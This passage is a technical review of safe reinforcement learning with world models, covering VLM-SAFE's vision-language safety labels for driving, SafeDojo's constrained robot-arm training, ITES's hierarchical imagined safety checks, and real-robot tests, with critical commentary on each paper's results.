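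"Safe" can also mean different things in the same game. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) counts steps on the grass in Car-Racing, so a car that cuts a corner without skidding would be unsafe in this paper but safe in the one that measures skidding. The paper trains its policies entirely inside a learned simulator and reports no unsafe steps during training. DrQ-v2, a method without a world model, spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned. But DrQ-v2 was not instructed to avoid the grass, and a learned simulator still has to be trained on driving data.

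### Does training on predictions make a car reckless?

In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), DreamerV3 had the highest average speed (39.7 km/h) in 50 simulated test drives with new random seeds, but it collided more often and covered less distance than the paper's own agent, Dreamer-SAC. The paper suggests that training a policy only on predicted experience amplifies the model's errors about dangerous moments. The Dreamer-SAC agent also trains its policy on real experience, and it tends to slow down behind a slower vehicle.

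This explanation fits what is known about model exploitation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Dreamer-SAC differs from DreamerV3 in its learning algorithm as well as its data. PPO and SAC, which learn only from real experience, were also less reliable than Dreamer-SAC, so real experience alone doesn't explain its reliability.

### VLM-SAFE: danger labels from a vision-language model

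A cost of 1 for a collision says nothing about a child standing near the kerb. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, try to supply such judgements with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Their method has three stages:

1. Trained DreamerV3 agents drive in CARLA, a city traffic simulator, and the researchers record the results.
2. The vision-language model Qwen-VL-8B receives the front camera image and the car's speed from each recorded step. It outputs a safety score α between 0 and 1. The prompt gives reference points, such as 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.7 for ordinary city traffic, 0.3 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian in the lane.
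3. A DreamerV3 world model learns to predict this score alongside reward and cost, and the policy trains offline with its help.

The vision-language model is too slow to run constantly, but it is not needed after the second stage because the world model then predicts the score.

The policy learns to repeat recorded actions, with more weight on those that earned more reward than expected. The score scales this weight:

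$$w=\big(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\,\alpha\big)\,e^{\beta A^r}$$

A^r is the extra reward expected from the action, β controls how much that affects the weight, and ε keeps the weight above zero. With ε = 0.1, the bracket is 0.91 on a quiet road (α = 0.9) and 0.28 with a pedestrian ahead (α = 0.2), so the agent learns less about pursuing reward from dangerous situations. Every action in a given situation gets the same factor, so the agent can't use the score to tell which action is safer. It learns that from an ordinary cost signal with an augmented Lagrangian. FOSP, whose design VLM-SAFE largely follows, instead gives more weight to low-cost actions when a violation seems likely.

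Qu and colleagues also trained a version without the labels, which isolates their effect:

| Task | Score, without → with labels | Cost, without → with labels | Arrivals with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes | 283 → 272 | 21.6 → 18.8 | 20% |
| Lane merge | 79 → 147 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 26% |
| Left turn | 215 → 232 | 3.8 → 1.8 | 52% |
| Navigation | 603 → 492 | 46.4 → 42.1 | 1% |
| Right turn | 61 → 113 | 3.7 → 2.8 | 19% |
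| Roundabout | 104 → 110 | 4.1 → 3.7 | 8% |

The labels lowered the average cost on all six tasks, and the score fell on only two. The costs varied a lot, though. On left turns, the version without labels had an average cost of 3.8 with a spread of 3.2. Plain DreamerV3 had about the same cost as VLM-SAFE on both kinds of turn.

The absolute results are poor. The car seldom reached its destination, and on two tasks its cost was well above the researchers' limit of 10. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method with neither a world model nor a cost limit, reached the destination in 60% of right turns and had a lower cost on that task. But when the researchers increased the number of vehicles on the four-lane road from 50 to 150, VLM-SAFE's score fell less than FOSP's (48% compared with 59%), although both scores varied widely.

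### When the labels are wrong

The vision-language model's scores generally fell as the simulator's own measure of risk rose, but they could stay high when that measure was above 0.9, which usually means a crash is imminent or has just happened. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model and the lack of accidents in recordings of expert driving. Also, some of the accidents were rear-end collisions caused by another vehicle, which a front camera can't show.

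To fix this, they cap the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator reports a risk above 0.9. They call 0.4 the "danger" level, but their prompt assigns 0.4 to a yellow light and 0.2 to danger. With ε = 0.1, a score of 0.4 still gives a weight of 0.46, so the policy still learns to pursue reward in crash situations at almost half strength. The correction also relies on the simulator's risk signal, although the vision-language model was meant to avoid the need to define danger by hand. Recordings from real roads would need another way to flag these moments.

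If a label is wrong, the world model learns to predict it and may then assign a high safety score to similar situations in imagination. The separate cost signal offers some protection, but only against dangers it covers. The test also differs from real driving because the agent's input is a bird's-eye view instead of the front camera image. This view shows the planned route and the other vehicles' intentions, which a real car would have to infer.

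### The move to larger models

Some driving and robotics projects in 2026 replaced Dreamer's compact recurrent model with a much larger one. *DreamerAD* (2026) trains a driving policy in the latent space of a world model whose predictions people can view as images. It makes the model 80 times faster with shortcut forcing, which Dreamer 4 also uses. In several test scenes, the policy drove too fast and hit stationary cars before it trained in the world model, but stopped behind them afterwards. It scored 87.7 on NavSim v2, a benchmark built from recorded driving. That score combines safety with progress and comfort, so it can't be compared with a cost return.

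*SafeDojo* is further from Dreamer and isn't derived from it. Its world model is a fine-tuned version of the video generator Wan 2.2. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements.

For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 attempts and the world model generates a video of each. One network scores progress in the video, and the cost head predicts contact with obstacles from the planned actions. The policy then shifts towards attempts that did better than the average of the 16, with a Lagrange multiplier weighting the predicted cost. The researchers trained the predictors on 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of four tasks, and half of those attempts included a collision.

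The cost of an attempt is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, with a limit of 0.2. If the model predicts a three-step contact with certainty and no other contact, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. The limit therefore allows brief contact, even though the evaluation counts any contact as a failure.

The simulated tests used 16 tabletop tasks, with obstacles either near the target object or further along the arm's path. SafeDojo trained only with obstacles near the target. In that setting, it completed the task without a collision in 53.3% of trials, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, a constrained method without a world model. With obstacles further along the path, the figures were 49.6% and 49.5%, a difference of one trial in 800 if each task had 50 trials, as the percentages imply. AEGIS, a filter that corrects actions using known geometry, completed only about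 a third of the tasks, even counting those with collisions.

SafeDojo was also sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. On one task, safe success was 38% with a value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Removing the cost head lowered safe success from 48% to 38%, a smaller drop than a poor starting value can cause. With the chosen value of 0.2, the predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit, yet the arm hit something in 28% of the trials on that task. The paper acknowledges that meeting the limit in imagination doesn't establish that the policy meets a cost limit in use.

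### Imagined safety over longer tasks

To reach harder tasks, *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* divides the task and keeps the world model small instead of using a larger one. Its method, ITES, isn't a Dreamer descendant, since it averages the predictions of several simple networks and has no RSSM.

In ITES, a high-level policy regularly picks a nearby subgoal, and a low-level policy moves the robot there. A cost model estimates whether the subgoal is safe. To check the route, ITES runs the low-level policy in the world model for a random number of steps towards the subgoal, and the cost model scores only the final state. Over many updates, these final states cover the whole route. Adding up the cost of every simulated step made training less stable. Subgoals are about 10 steps away, so the world model never has to predict far ahead.

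The main tests, all simulated and with five training runs per method, involved a four-legged "ant" in a maze and an arm pushing an object:

| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | SafeDreamer success | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

The reward depended on the straight-line distance to the goal, so in the mazes the ant had to give up reward at first to get around a wall. SafeDreamer's ant never managed this and kept its cost low in the C-shaped maze mainly by staying still. Most of the difference in success seems to come from the subgoals rather than imagined safety, because a hierarchical method with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier also succeeded in about 90% of trials in the C-shaped maze. ITES had 42% less cost than that method.

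The paper says that ITES stayed within the cost limit of 25 in every run, but its results for the C-shaped maze make this doubtful. The reported cost there is 15.2, with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

On two ordinary Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 40, ITES had returns of 19.6 and 18.3, well above SafeDreamer's. But the SafeDreamer figures match the ones in the SPOWL paper, so they probably come from the same runs and don't confirm the earlier result.

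### Physical robots

SafeDojo's researchers also measured safety in the real world. They put a box in the path of Franka robot arms and ran five tasks ten times with each method:

| Method | Task completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| SafeVLA | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| WoVR | 33 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

WoVR also trains in a world model but has no cost limit, and its arm hit the box in two-thirds of its successful trials. SafeDojo's arm needed only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task to adapt to the real setting, because it had learned about collisions entirely in simulation. The paper doesn't report contacts in failed trials, so SafeDojo's arm may have hit the box in anywhere from 3 to 15 trials.

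Physical tests of Dreamer policies with a cost limit are much rarer. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a robot arm controlled by FOSP still hit an obstacle in 14 of 60 trials after fine-tuning. Dreamer's world model has also worked on real robot arms as part of a latent safety filter.

None of the driving systems above has controlled a real car in these papers. The closest test used a remote-controlled race car. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with 25,000 real steps from a safe policy, then let the car keep learning on the track. Their method draws several plausible models and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in all of them. Unlike LAMBDA, it has a formula for how many models are enough to guarantee safety. That number can be very large, but far fewer were sufficient in practice. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via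 Policy Priors*, has also learned safely on real hardware.

Neither method uses a Dreamer world model. The race car made 60 decisions per second, which would leave SafeDreamer's planner less than 0.2 milliseconds for each world-model step.
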